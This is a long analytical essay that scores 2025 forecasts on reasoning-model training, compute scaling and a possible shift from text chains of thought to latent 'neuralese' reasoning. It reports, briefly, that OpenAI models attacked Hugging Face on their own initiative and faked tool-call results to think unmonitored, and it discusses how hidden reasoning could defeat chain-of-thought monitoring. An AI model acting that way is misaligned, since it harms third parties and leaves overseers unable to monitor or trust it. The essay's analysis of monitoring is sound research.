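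The remaining reason is that developers want to read the reasoning. A 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, urged developers to study how to keep chains of thought readable and to consider readability when choosing how to build a model. OpenAI has monitored chains of thought to catch misbehaviour during training. Wildeford told Kahn that chains of thought were also one of the few ways to reconstruct what happened in July 2026, when several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face on their own initiative.

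Unlike the technical obstacles, this restraint is voluntary. OpenAI says in Astra's system card that it won't accept a further loss of monitoring beyond some limit unless it finds new ways to show that its models are aligned. It is also working on alternatives, including methods that read a model's internal activity directly. If those succeed, the company will have less reason to require its models to reason in text. It could also face strong pressure to follow if a competitor gains a clear advantage from deeper silent reasoning before the alternatives are ready.

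Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, made this point in his reply to Pachocki. He wrote that others might go further even if OpenAI does not, and asked Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard with proper technical specifications. As a modest first step, Sheffield and colleagues have proposed that companies publish the serial depth of their models. Astra's depth has been given as a ratio to that of GPT-4, which OpenAI has not disclosed, so publishing the actual figure would give outsiders a number they could compare.

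## Forecasts of how far reasoning training would scale

The training claim depends on reinforcement learning continuing to improve models as companies spend more on it. Forecasters in early 2025 expected that spending to grow very fast because it had started so low. They were less sure what would happen once it matched the spending on pre-training. As far as outsiders can check, their forecasts about computing have held up fairly well, but the expectation that progress would slow as a result has not.

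### From a million dollars to billions

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made an early forecast in January 2025, the week after DeepSeek released R1. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, he wrote that all companies were still spending little on reinforcement learning, so "spending $1M instead of $0.1M is enough to get huge gains". He added that companies were working quickly to raise this spending "to hundreds of millions and billions". He didn't say when spending would reach that level, or whether he meant a single training run or a company's total spending on the method, including failed experiments.

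At least one company probably spent hundreds of millions of dollars on reinforcement learning within about six months. In July 2025, Elon Musk's xAI launched Grok 4 with a chart suggesting that reinforcement learning had taken about as much computing as pre-training. According to Ord, xAI used 200,000 graphics processors. At a typical rental price of $2 per processor per hour, three weeks of reinforcement learning on all of them would cost about $200 million.

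Evidence of spending in the billions is harder to find. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) reports a clarification from Anthropic that the figure covers reinforcement learning as well as pre-training. DeepSeek spent about $6 million on the 3 × 10²⁴ operations of V3's pre-training. At that rate, 10²⁶ operations would cost $200 million, so most of these Claude models probably cost well under a billion dollars to train, even with pre-training included. The largest models may have exceeded 10²⁶ operations, though, and a company's experiments can cost far more than its final training runs.

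Amodei also called early 2025 a "crossover point" at which several companies could make good reasoning models, and he expected this period to end quickly as budgets grew. It hasn't obviously ended. Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3, two strong open 2026 models from different companies, both reason by default.

### When the two budgets would meet

In May 2025 Josh You of Epoch AI estimated how long reasoning training could keep growing so fast. He started with R1, whose reinforcement learning took an estimated 6 × 10²³ operations, while the largest training runs of any kind took more than 10²⁶. OpenAI had increased reasoning training tenfold between o1 and o3, which came out about four months apart, so he assumed a tenfold increase every three to five months. Total training compute was growing only about fourfold a year.

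The time until the two meet is

months = log₁₀(largest run ÷ reasoning training) ÷ (1/m − log₁₀(4)/12)

where m is the number of months that reasoning training takes to grow tenfold. The largest runs were about 167 times the size of R1's reinforcement learning, or 2.2 tenfold steps. If m is 4, reasoning training climbs 0.25 of a step each month while the largest runs climb 0.05. The gap closes at 0.20 of a step a month and disappears after 11 months.

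| Starting point for reasoning training | Tenfold every 3 months | Every 4 months | Every 5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 × 10²³ operations | 10 months | 14 months | 19 months |
| 6 × 10²³ (estimate for R1) | 8 months | 11 months | 15 months |
| 6 × 10²⁴ (ten times R1) | 4 months | 6 months | 8 months |

The first row uses the processor time that DeepSeek published later. If the chips ran at 30% of their top speed, that time implies about a quarter as much computing as the estimate for R1. The last row allows for OpenAI being well ahead of DeepSeek. Even large errors in the starting point move the date by only a few months, because growth was so fast.

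Once reasoning training compute caught up with total training compute, it could grow no faster than the total. A tenfold increase would then take 20 months instead of four. If every tenfold increase improves a model by about the same amount, extra compute would improve models only a fifth as fast. For this reason, Josh You suggested that progress in reasoning models "may slow down" then.

He called this only a possibility. Progress might stall earlier if companies ran out of suitable problems to train on, or if finding the right problems and rewards took many expensive experiments. But it might also stay fast if most of the gains so far had come from better data and algorithms. He was more confident that models would improve beyond o3, and they soon did.

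Outsiders also can't infer a company's reasoning budget from how well its models perform. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning first learned by imitating the reasoning of OpenAI's o3-mini. It then scored impressively after generating only about 460 million tokens in reinforcement learning, less than a thousandth of the number estimated for R1.

### What companies have disclosed since

If xAI's chart means what it appears to mean, the prediction that pre-training and reinforcement learning budgets would meet came true there with Grok 4, which came out six months after R1, at the early end of the forecast range. In November 2025, Ord guessed that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached the same point but were probably close. These three companies' figures don't separate pre-training from reinforcement learning, so for them the prediction is plausible but unconfirmed. Epoch AI's *Three issues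 undermining compute based AI policies* is consistent with the prediction. It says that pre-training made up 90–99% of training compute when the European Union drafted its AI Act, but that companies now also spend heavily on reasoning training and on generating data.

The prediction that the tenfold growth had to end is much easier to score. If reasoning training had started at R1's level in January 2025 and kept growing tenfold every five months, it would have reached more than 10²⁸ operations by December 2026. Most of that year's Claude models used less than a hundredth of that amount for all their training. Nobody could have bought that much computing, so the prediction was safe, but it was the main point of the analysis.

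The disclosure also complicates the assumption about total training compute. If the largest runs had grown fourfold a year from 10²⁶ operations in May 2025, they would have reached about 9 × 10²⁶ by December 2026. Most new Claude models used less than a ninth of this. This doesn't contradict the trend, which describes only the largest runs, but it means that a company could advance the frontier without matching them.

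Even Anthropic seems to have said different things about the size of its models. According to a note that Willison (2025) published, the company said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars and was not a 10²⁶-operation model, though "future models will be much bigger". At DeepSeek's price, $30 million buys 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations, so later Claude models could be six times as big and still stay under 10²⁶ operations.

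### Whether progress slowed

Anthropic keeps its own version of Epoch AI's capability index, and on it o1 scores 142.5 and o3 scores 149, according to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. A tenfold increase in reasoning training therefore came with a gain of 6.5 points. If that rate held, the suggested slowdown would look like this:

| Growth of reasoning training | Points gained a year |
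|---|---|
| Tenfold every four months | 19.5 |
| Fourfold a year | 3.9 |

*Seth Lifland's Shortform* (Lifland, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 was the best public model on this index in December 2026, at 179.4. It stood 30 points above o3 after 20 months, a gain of about 18 points a year. Progress continued almost as if reasoning training had kept growing tenfold every four months, which it can't have.

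These rates are rough because they rest on a single step from o1 to o3, which surely differed in other ways too, and because Anthropic tested models under varying conditions. But METR also found no slowdown. In a report on Anthropic, it estimated that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the estimate's uncertainty range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

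Kaplan's explanation is that algorithms improved quickly. His colleague Sam McCandlish also said that much of the recent gain came from better algorithms, not only more compute, as IT之家 reports in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). In January 2025, Amodei had guessed that such improvements were equivalent to increasing compute about fourfold each year. Combined with fourfold annual growth in actual compute, that would be equal to a 16-fold increase each year, or about 8 points on Anthropic's index. The observed 18 points would require even faster improvement in algorithms, or gains from something other than reasoning training.

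The compute forecast was broadly right, but the suggested slowdown has not happened. This is a smaller miss than it would be for an unqualified prediction, because the analysis included the reason a slowdown might not happen.

### Ord's "end of the line"

Ord's forecast of November 2025 was stronger. He expected "another jump or two in reasoning ability beyond GPT-5" from scaling up reinforcement learning by a further 10 or 100 times, and then "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling". The benefit of each tenfold increase, which he equates with writing about three times as many tokens, stays the same. Its cost rises sharply once reinforcement learning is as large as pre-training:

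| Reinforcement learning (pre-training = 1) | Total training compute | Increase over the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2 times |

Ord then asked how much more reinforcement learning it would take to match the improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which had required about 100 times as much pre-training. Earlier studies estimated that a similar improvement would take about 1,000 times as much computing at answer time. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many tenfold increases in computing, so it would take a millionfold increase. For xAI, that would mean replacing every processor in its data centre with five new data centres of the same size. Ord attributes the inefficiency partly to how little a model learns from each reward. For the same amount of computing, reinforcement learning provides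 less than a ten-thousandth as much information as predicting the next token.

The arithmetic is sound if the methods stay the same, and no company has come close to another millionfold increase. Nobody can check the "jump or two" directly, because companies don't publish how much reinforcement learning their newer models received.

His broader conclusions have fared worse. He expected most further gains from reinforcement learning to come from longer reasoning, but GPT-6 Astra was more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol while using far fewer tokens on programming tasks. Better training evidently raised performance without always requiring longer answers.

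He also feared that companies were losing the ability to turn more computing power into more intelligence, because pre-training had stalled and reinforcement learning was about to become too expensive. Pre-training had indeed stalled at OpenAI, at least. *gw's Shortform* (2026) describes it as common knowledge that the company had failed to scale up pre-training for two years. The cause may have been economic rather than technical. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* argues that companies had to divide scarce computing power between pre-training, later training and serving users, and that larger pre-training runs lost out.

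Pre-training then recovered. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed figures that OpenAI published for 13 base models. A measure of how badly each model predicted unseen code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the same figures as evidence from inside a closed company that pre-training still works. Ord's main error in his forecast was therefore to treat the alternatives to reinforcement learning as exhausted.

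### How far reasoning would spread

Other forecasts concerned which tasks reasoning training would improve. In early 2025, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued in Interconnects' *Why reasoning models will generalize* that the benefits would spread well beyond mathematics and code. He thought that working in small written steps suits language models in general, and that training would also teach them to use more computation on harder problems, which is useful in any subject. "By the end of 2025 we should have ample evidence of this," he wrote.

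Lambert expected reasoning models to become superhuman within the next three years at tasks where a program can check the answer. He also expected them to beat ordinary models in many unexpected fields over that period, and to do better on most remaining tasks at a higher cost.

Most of this forecast has come true. Reasoning raised scores on most of the benchmarks in Epoch AI's 2025 comparison, though it still helps little when a model has misread a picture. The forecast set no threshold for "ample evidence", which made it hard to prove wrong, but its direction and its warning about cost were both right.

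Lambert also noted that Anthropic might never release a separate reasoning model. He quoted Amodei as saying that reasoning and ordinary answering lie on a continuous spectrum. Soon afterwards, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which did both. This is one of the clearest successes among the early forecasts, and it counts against the product claim.

Matthew Barnett of Epoch AI expected a more uneven outcome. In early 2025 he gave a roughly 3 in 5 chance that AI would surpass top human mathematicians at proving theorems by the end of 2027. To meet his test, an AI given 30 days to prove or disprove an arbitrary statement would have to succeed more often than any individual mathematician could in the same time. He expected agents that reliably operate a computer to arrive significantly later, because most jobs involve skills that nobody has written down and results that are expensive to check.

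Nobody has run that contest, and the deadline is a year away. But AI has solved hundreds of open mathematical problems since he made the forecast, so it now looks more likely to come true.

The prediction about other work is harder to judge. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares estimates extrapolated from benchmarks with how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For tasks on which the models succeed 80% of the time, the benchmark-based estimates of task length were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. This supports Barnett's view that messy work would lag. Despite the lag, OpenAI and Anthropic together reached $100 billion in annualised revenue by July 2026.

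### Forecasts scored by Benjamin Todd

That revenue figure comes from Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, a review of 18 months of forecasts published in October. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and careers, had argued in March 2025 that four things would keep driving progress through 2028: pre-training, reinforcement learning, test-time compute, and software that lets models act as agents. In August 2025 he also gave a forecasting panel specific numbers:

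| Measure | Todd's forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | 6 hours by end of 2026 | On track in October 2026 |
| Revenue of leading AI companies | $225 billion by end of 2026 | Probably too high |

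He had expected FrontierMath scores to reach 97% only in 2030, but his forecasts for both benchmarks were still higher than most people's. The general public and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI researchers did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025, he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged what steady progress looks like on a benchmark. When scores are low, a rise from 2% to 4% is about as much progress as one from 10% to 20%, so someone who sees a score go from 10% to 20% and expects 30% next is unknowingly predicting a slowdown.

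Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would solve something like a Millennium Prize problem in about 2054. These are seven famous problems, each with a million-dollar reward. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. Todd had given a 7% chance that AI would do this by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was among the few who had predicted such progress, in July 2025. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

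Marcus was wrong about mathematics, where programs can check many answers and reinforcement learning gets the most feedback. His mistake is much weaker evidence about whether the method will keep improving models in other fields, which many sceptics doubt.

### Why fast progress doesn't credit reasoning training by itself

All four of Todd's drivers were operating between his forecast and the 94% score on FrontierMath. The score would have been just as surprising if pre-training had produced most of the gain. Crediting the gain to reinforcement learning requires a comparison in which the other drivers change little.

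Kaplan's post contains one. Pre-training loss measures how badly a base model predicts text, and reinforcement learning can't affect it because it comes later. Models with the same loss can therefore show how much the later stages add. Faisal gives the figures, with capability scores from Anthropic's index:

| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
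| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points with almost no change in loss. GPT-4.5, with better pre-training but no long reasoning, gained only 10 points. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly identical losses, and their scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140. Lorica (2026) concludes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that much of OpenAI's gain came from reinforcement learning.

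This is strong evidence for the training claim as it stood in early 2025. But the 22 points also include the benefit of longer answers and any other improvements OpenAI made after pre-training. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) adds that the index results come from tests with different settings.

No such comparison is available for most of the progress in 2026, when OpenAI's pre-training improved quickly too. Even the pre-training gains have several causes. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using methods and public data from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over that period, while better model designs and training methods made it 3.7 times as efficient.

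The timing of the acceleration is also inconclusive. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index has grown nearly twice as fast since April 2024, which "roughly coincides" with the rise of reasoning models. But April was five months before o1 was released. METR's time horizons began growing faster that October, which fits o1's release better.

There are two competing explanations for the speed-up since late 2025. METR attributes most of it to AI doing AI research, according to Mowshowitz. The blogger nostalgebraist suggests another in a late 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025, and neither company has sped up twice. nostalgebraist therefore asks whether Anthropic simply got the benefit of large-scale reinforcement learning a year later. If so,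 reasoning training explains both speed-ups. However, Anthropic had released a reasoning model in February 2025, so this explanation has to assume that the company scaled up the training much later.

Policy may also affect how much companies use reinforcement learning. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI has proposed that companies agree not to push pre-training loss below common limits until they can better understand and monitor their models. Kaplan objects that a limit on loss alone would miss gains from reinforcement learning. It would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 is more capable. Such a limit would also give companies a reason to do more reinforcement learning on weaker base models, even where better pre-training would be cheaper.

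## Forecasts that text would give way to latent reasoning, and how to check them

In 2025 several forecasters predicted when leading models would stop reasoning only in text. Most of the dates they gave fall in 2027, so it is too early to score them. But GPT-6 Astra already shows that the results will depend heavily on how the forecasts are worded. If the reports about its looped design are right, it probably counts as latent reasoning under the rules of one forecasting question and falls far short under the rules of others.

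### A breakthrough in March 2027

The best-known date for a switch to latent reasoning is March 2027, from the month-by-month scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, April 2025). In that month, a fictional company called OpenBrain, with the help of thousands of AI researchers, gives its next model "neuralese recurrence and memory". The model feeds its internal state back to its early layers, as Coconut does, and stores long-term memories as lists of numbers instead of written notes.

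The argument for switching to latent reasoning is that a token carries very little information. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys log₂ 100,000, or about 16.6 bits. An internal state of 8,192 numbers at 16 bits each holds 131,072 bits, nearly 8,000 times as many. But the extra capacity helps only if the model has useful information to put in it. Coconut had this extra capacity and still did worse than written reasoning on grade-school mathematics.

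Kokotajlo and colleagues also explained why no leading company had switched by 2025. Recurrence makes pre-training much less efficient, and the later stages of training, where it does less harm, were still a small part of the total. They expected the trade-off to be much better by April 2027, because techniques would improve and the later stages would use a larger share of computing. xAI apparently did give the later stages a larger share with Grok 4, three months after the scenario appeared. No leading company has announced full recurrence since.

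The forecast will be hard to score even after March 2027, because it has no probability attached. In the scenario, OpenBrain keeps the new model in-house, and a real company could do the same without outsiders finding out. The breakthrough also depends on AI already doing much of the research, which the scenario's writers came to expect later than they first did. In July 2025 they moved their median date for a superhuman AI programmer back by a year and a half.

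AI 2027 also allowed for other outcomes. Models might learn to think in an artificial language, or developers might train chains of thought to look harmless until they no longer revealed much. The first AI systems to automate AI research might still think in mostly faithful English. If March 2027 passes without neuralese, the scenario's date will have been wrong, but its broader worry about unreadable reasoning could still come true.

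*My AI Predictions for 2027* predicted the opposite, that language models would "still use text-based chain-of-thought, not neuralese". It also predicted broad agreement that language models were reaching a plateau, which looks wrong after the progress of 2026. The prediction about text may still come true, because models could keep using text whether or not progress slows.

### Thin markets with similar dates

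Two months after the scenario appeared, the forecasting site Metaculus opened a question on the same idea, *When will an AI model using neuralese recurrence be first released* (2025). By August 2025, 13 people had answered. Their combined forecast had a median of 19 June 2027, and its middle half ran from September 2026 to September 2028. It gave a 10% chance of a release after the start of 2030. According to a comment on *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* (Arike, 2025), the median later moved to 11 October 2027.

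On another site, Manifold, users bet play money on an outcome, and the price serves as a probability. Several of its questions concern latent reasoning, under quite different rules:

- Manifold's *By what date will at least one SOTA reasoning model use neuralese?* requires a design in which an internal activation can go through part of the network "an arbitrary number of times" without becoming a token. "SOTA", or state of the art, covers roughly the three to five best models.
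- Manifold's *By what date will all SOTA reasoning models use neuralese?* applies the same rule to all of those models.
- Manifold's question about reasoning in latent space requires only that the best reasoning model run the same weights again on its own hidden state before it writes a token.
- Manifold's *Will a SotA AI model be trained to think in "neuralese"* depends on whether people can follow the model's thinking.
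- Manifold's *Will early transformative AIs primarily use text?*, by the AI safety researcher Fabien Roger, concerns the first AI system that speeds up AI progress thirtyfold. Here a high price is a bet on text.

| Question | Chance | Traders | Date of the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one leading model | 38% by January 2027, 50% by July 2027 | 7 | December 2025 |
| All leading models | 34% by January 2027 | 2 | December 2025 |
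| Best model reuses its weights | 39% by January 2027, 57% by January 2028 | 16 | April 2026 |
| People can't follow the reasoning | 70% by the end of 2030 | 22 | February 2026 |
| First transformative AI uses mainly text | 47% | 10 | December 2025 |

These markets have so few traders that one person can move a price a lot, and some of the prices contradict each other. In December 2025, the chance that *all* leading models would use neuralese by July 2028 was 59%, while the chance that *at least one* would was 57%. The first can't be more likely than the second, so at least one price was wrong. Roger's question fell from 56% in May 2025, when Manifold listed nine traders, to 47% in December, when it listed ten.

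The forecasts of a switch between March and July 2027 also provide little support for one another. Many respondents had probably read *AI 2027*, and the question about whether people can follow the reasoning came from a list of predictions by Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario.

The similar prices of 38% and 39% don't show agreement either. Any model with unlimited recurrence also reuses its weights, so the weight-reuse rule is much easier to meet. But it applies only to the single best model, while the other question allows any of the top few. All these prices predate Astra's release.

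### Arguments for and against a switch

Rauno Arike, who studies hidden reasoning at the research group Aether, collected six arguments for a move to neuralese and seven against it. The argument about training compute matters most for the timing, because the way companies divide that compute is changing. Arike estimates that until recently they used about a hundred times as much for pre-training as for later training. Full recurrence is inefficient mainly in pre-training, so that ratio was a strong reason not to use it.

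Suppose recurrence makes pre-training ten times as expensive and leaves later training unchanged:

| Pre-training : later training | Ordinary model | Recurrent model | Increase in total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 : 1 | 101 | 1,001 | 9.9 times |
| 1 : 1 | 2 | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 1 : 10 | 11 | 20 | 1.8 times |

So the penalty would still be heavy even if spending were equal, as with Grok 4. A company would do better to pre-train an ordinary transformer and convert it afterwards. Arike mentions this approach and notes that Hao and colleagues used it with Coconut, but their results were not good enough for anyone to scale it up.

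Training time is another obstacle, because a deeper computation takes longer to process each batch of text. A training run rarely lasts more than six months, so if extra depth doubles the time per batch, only half as many batches fit into the run. Developers can make the batches larger, but beyond a certain size this helps very little. They would therefore have to give up training data for depth, which is worthwhile only if the deeper model learns more from each example.

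Arike also bases the case for text on what models have to produce. Essays, emails and computer code are all written in human symbols, so a model that thought in something very different would have to translate. If its hidden concepts stayed close to human ones, it would gain less from keeping them hidden. This makes language a natural outcome of training, though it doesn't show that language is the best medium in the long run. Arike points out that a model able to compute for any length of time without writing could do everything a text-based reasoner can, and skip the writing whenever that was more efficient.

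Comparisons with people can support either side. Einstein wrote that words seemed to play no role in his thinking, but most people find it useful to write things down. Arike gives such comparisons little weight.

The history of recurrent networks is better evidence against these forecasts. Researchers have known for 30 years that long chains of recurrence make training unstable, and in 2025 no language model of this kind worked at scale. If Astra does loop, the argument is weaker for models that loop a few times, but it is still strong against replacing a chain of thought with thousands of steps that produce no text.

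Companies also benefit from reasoning they can read, because it helps them find faults in a model and detect misuse. A reply under Arike's post adds that it helps researchers see what a model is bad at and design training to fix it, so giving it up could slow later improvements. For safety reasons, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises developers to prefer designs that need a chain of thought for serial reasoning, until other methods give similar insight. But that advice applies only "all else equal", and the choice is harder when a model that reasons without text is much better. Arike doubted that companies would accept a large loss of performance for long.

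After setting out all 13 arguments, Arike had no confident view on whether neuralese would eventually replace text, but was slightly more optimistic about text than the 47% forecast on Roger's question implied.

Several commenters thought the arguments left out another way for models to reason outside the text. A model that keeps learning while in use could store its conclusions in its weights, where nobody can read them, and still write an ordinary chain of thought. Sheffield and colleagues count weight updates during an answer towards serial depth, but not training between answers. A forecasting question about loops or serial depth could therefore resolve in favor of text even if much of a model's thinking carried over between tasks in its weights.

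### GPT-6 Astra under each rule

Astra is the first leading model for which these rules give different answers:

| Rule for latent reasoning | Does Astra meet it? |
|---|---|
| Reuses its weights on a hidden state | Yes, if it loops and ranked as the best model |
| Unlimited passes without a token | No, if its depth has a fixed limit |
| More than 100,000 serial operations outside text (Roger) | No, by a factor of about 100 |
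| More than 10,000 serial operations outside text (Arike) | No, by a factor of about 10 |
| People can't follow the reasoning | Probably not |

The original wording of this question excluded work "within a single forward pass", which could describe Astra's reported loops. But in November 2025 the question's creator clarified that models with recurrent blocks, which reuse the same weights, count. Under this rule two loops are enough, so Nanbeige's model, which runs 22 layers twice, counts as latent reasoning while an ordinary 44-layer network does not, although Raschka treats the two as nearly the same.

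OpenAI hasn't confirmed that Astra loops, so the creator would have to rely on press reports and inference. It's also uncertain whether Astra meets the requirement of being the best reasoning model. The creator will judge that mainly from tests such as FrontierMath and GPQA. On Artificial Analysis's general index, Astra only tied with Claude Fable 5.1. If the creator decides that Astra held first place at any time before January 2027, that date and all later ones resolve to yes.

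**Unlimited passes.** Jakub Pachocki said that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. That is a limit, so on OpenAI's account the model doesn't qualify. Arike guesses that it runs three or four loops. But the rule covers what "the architecture allows", which may be more than OpenAI uses. If OpenAI could raise the number of loops at will, as Ryan Greenblatt worries, a strict reader might say that the architecture already allows any number.

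The outcome could also depend on how Astra stores its intermediate results. The rules explicitly include a model that writes tokens but also passes continuous activations back to earlier layers. Astra would qualify if its loops share cache entries as *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* describes. If Pachocki's figure for depth covers only one token, it wouldn't rule this out. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) says Pachocki promised more details of the architecture, but the system card that followed gives neither a depth nor a number of loops.

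Roger set a limit of 100,000 operations in *Will early transformative AIs primarily use text to store intermediate thoughts*, written before o1. The limit counts only heavy operations such as matrix multiplications, at four per layer, so one forward pass of GPT-3 takes about 400. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's number of layers, but if it was 120, a pass took 480 operations, and a model twice as deep takes 960. Reaching Roger's limit would take about 250 loops of a network like GPT-3. Arike thought 100,000 was far outside the current approach and used 10,000 instead, which would still allow 25 such loops.

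A shared cache would change this result too. If each token added 400 operations to a hidden chain, the chain would pass 100,000 operations after about 250 tokens, the length of a short email.

The second part of Roger's definition of "primarily using text" could produce a misleading result. It also requires the model to use at least a million serial operations for its answer, counting those that pass through text. At 400 operations per token, that takes 2,500 tokens. Astra usually writes far more on hard tasks, but a later model that solved the same tasks in 1,000 tokens would fail the definition without doing any long latent reasoning. This becomes more likely as models learn to reach the same result with fewer tokens.

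Roger's question is about a system that lets AI companies make as much progress in 10 days as people with only the AI of 2020 would make in 300. Nobody has announced such a system, and Astra isn't one. To get earlier answers, Roger asked the same question about the first AI to pass a two-hour Turing test against expert judges, and about the first to solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first submission.

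The readability rule counts a chain of thought as "neuralese" if it starts out as normal language and becomes unintelligible through training. OpenAI reports in its safety overview that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning, but that it found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary text. People can apparently still follow what Astra writes, even if it leaves out more. A future model could meet this rule while reasoning entirely in tokens. The question would then resolve to "neuralese" even though the text claim still held.

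The Metaculus question is hard to apply to Astra. The question's title covers any AI model released to the public, but Huginn, a small looped model, had been public for four months when the question opened, so the forecasters must have had something more in mind. *AI 2027* describes recurrence that lets a model reason for longer without writing its thoughts down. A few loops per token are at most a small step toward that.

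### How much hidden reasoning is too much

Roger wanted an answer because safety plans that rely on reading a model's thoughts work only if those thoughts pass through text. For that purpose, 100,000 operations may be much too generous. Roger notes that a brain whose neurons take a millisecond each could do 100,000 serial operations in 100 seconds. By the same count, Astra's 960 operations would take about one second, yet the researchers who tested its immediate answers put its horizon at 15 to 40 minutes of human work. A network does so much in parallel at each step that the number of steps is a poor guide to how far it can think ahead.

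The test of silent calculation in the post about shared caches supports the same point. In the first version of the test, Astra could handle lists about seven times as long as GPT-4 could, though some of that lead came from shortcuts. Astra had at most twice GPT-4's depth, if Pachocki's figure covers the whole answer.

In *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, Arike considers how much depth a model would need to deceive its overseers. During the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's models faked the results of their own tool calls. This takes less planning than other kinds of deception, because a model only has to hide its first move and can then use the fake calls to do more unmonitored thinking. Arike doubts that twice GPT-4's depth is enough for a robust plan of this sort, but thinks 10 or 20 times might be. If GPT-4 has 120 layers, that would be 4,800 to 9,600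 operations, which is below even Arike's stricter limit. These are guesses, but they suggest that hidden reasoning could become dangerous well before models meet the forecasting questions' criteria for a switch.

### What one outcome can show

If no leading model qualifies by 1 January 2027, the 38% forecast for unlimited recurrence will look fairly good. The usual way to measure this is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome:

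score = (forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 38% scores (0.38 − 1)², or 0.38, if the event happens and 0.38², or 0.14, if it doesn't.

| Forecast | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| 38% | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 |

One result can't show whether 38% was the right number. A 38% forecast implies a 62% chance that the event won't happen, so a "no" would be unsurprising and a "yes" only slightly surprising. Even if 38% were exactly right for every question in a series, its average advantage over always saying 50% would be only 0.014 per question. Chance shifts the difference by about 0.12 on each question, so it would take around 260 independent questions to tell the two forecasters apart with reasonable confidence.

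On the same question, the market also gave a 22% chance for July 2026 and 50% for July 2027. These other dates don't add much evidence, because one qualifying model would settle all the remaining dates at once.

A question's resolution rule can affect a forecast's score more than the forecaster's skill does. Suppose the two Manifold creators both accept that Astra runs a few loops, with a fixed limit, and that it was the best model for a time. If nothing else qualifies, the question on reusing weights resolves yes and its 39% forecast scores 0.37, while the question on unlimited passes resolves no and its 38% forecast scores 0.14. The scores of these nearly identical forecasts would differ entirely because of the questions' definitions.

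### A test for each claim

Better tests would measure a quantity that doesn't depend on how people define neuralese. The tests below apply to the strongest general text model that each company has on sale on 31 December 2027. The first three rows cover OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the last row covers the ten companies with the highest scores on Artificial Analysis's general index.

| Claim | Quantity | The claim holds if | Source |
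|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Share of low-effort mistakes that high effort removes | At least 10%, at two of the three companies | Independent tests at each effort setting |
| Training | Reinforcement learning's share of training compute | At least 5%, at two of the three | Company reports (not yet published) |
| Text | Serial depth outside text, per token and per answer | Below 100,000 steps at all three | Company reports with outside checks (not yet published) |
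| Product | Share of flagships that can't reason before answering | At least 20% | Developers' documentation |

The compute test needs a hard benchmark. On the easy questions of Humanity's First Exam, high effort removed more than half of GPT-6.2 Astra's mistakes and none of Gemini 4 Neon's, but both models made so few mistakes that a handful of questions could change the result. A suitable benchmark would have at least 1,000 questions, and the model would get between 20% and 80% of them right at low effort. If it gets 60% right, removing a tenth of its mistakes would raise its score by four points, slightly more than the margin of error of about three. Testers should also publish the number of reasoning tokens used at each effort setting, because companies can change what "low" means.

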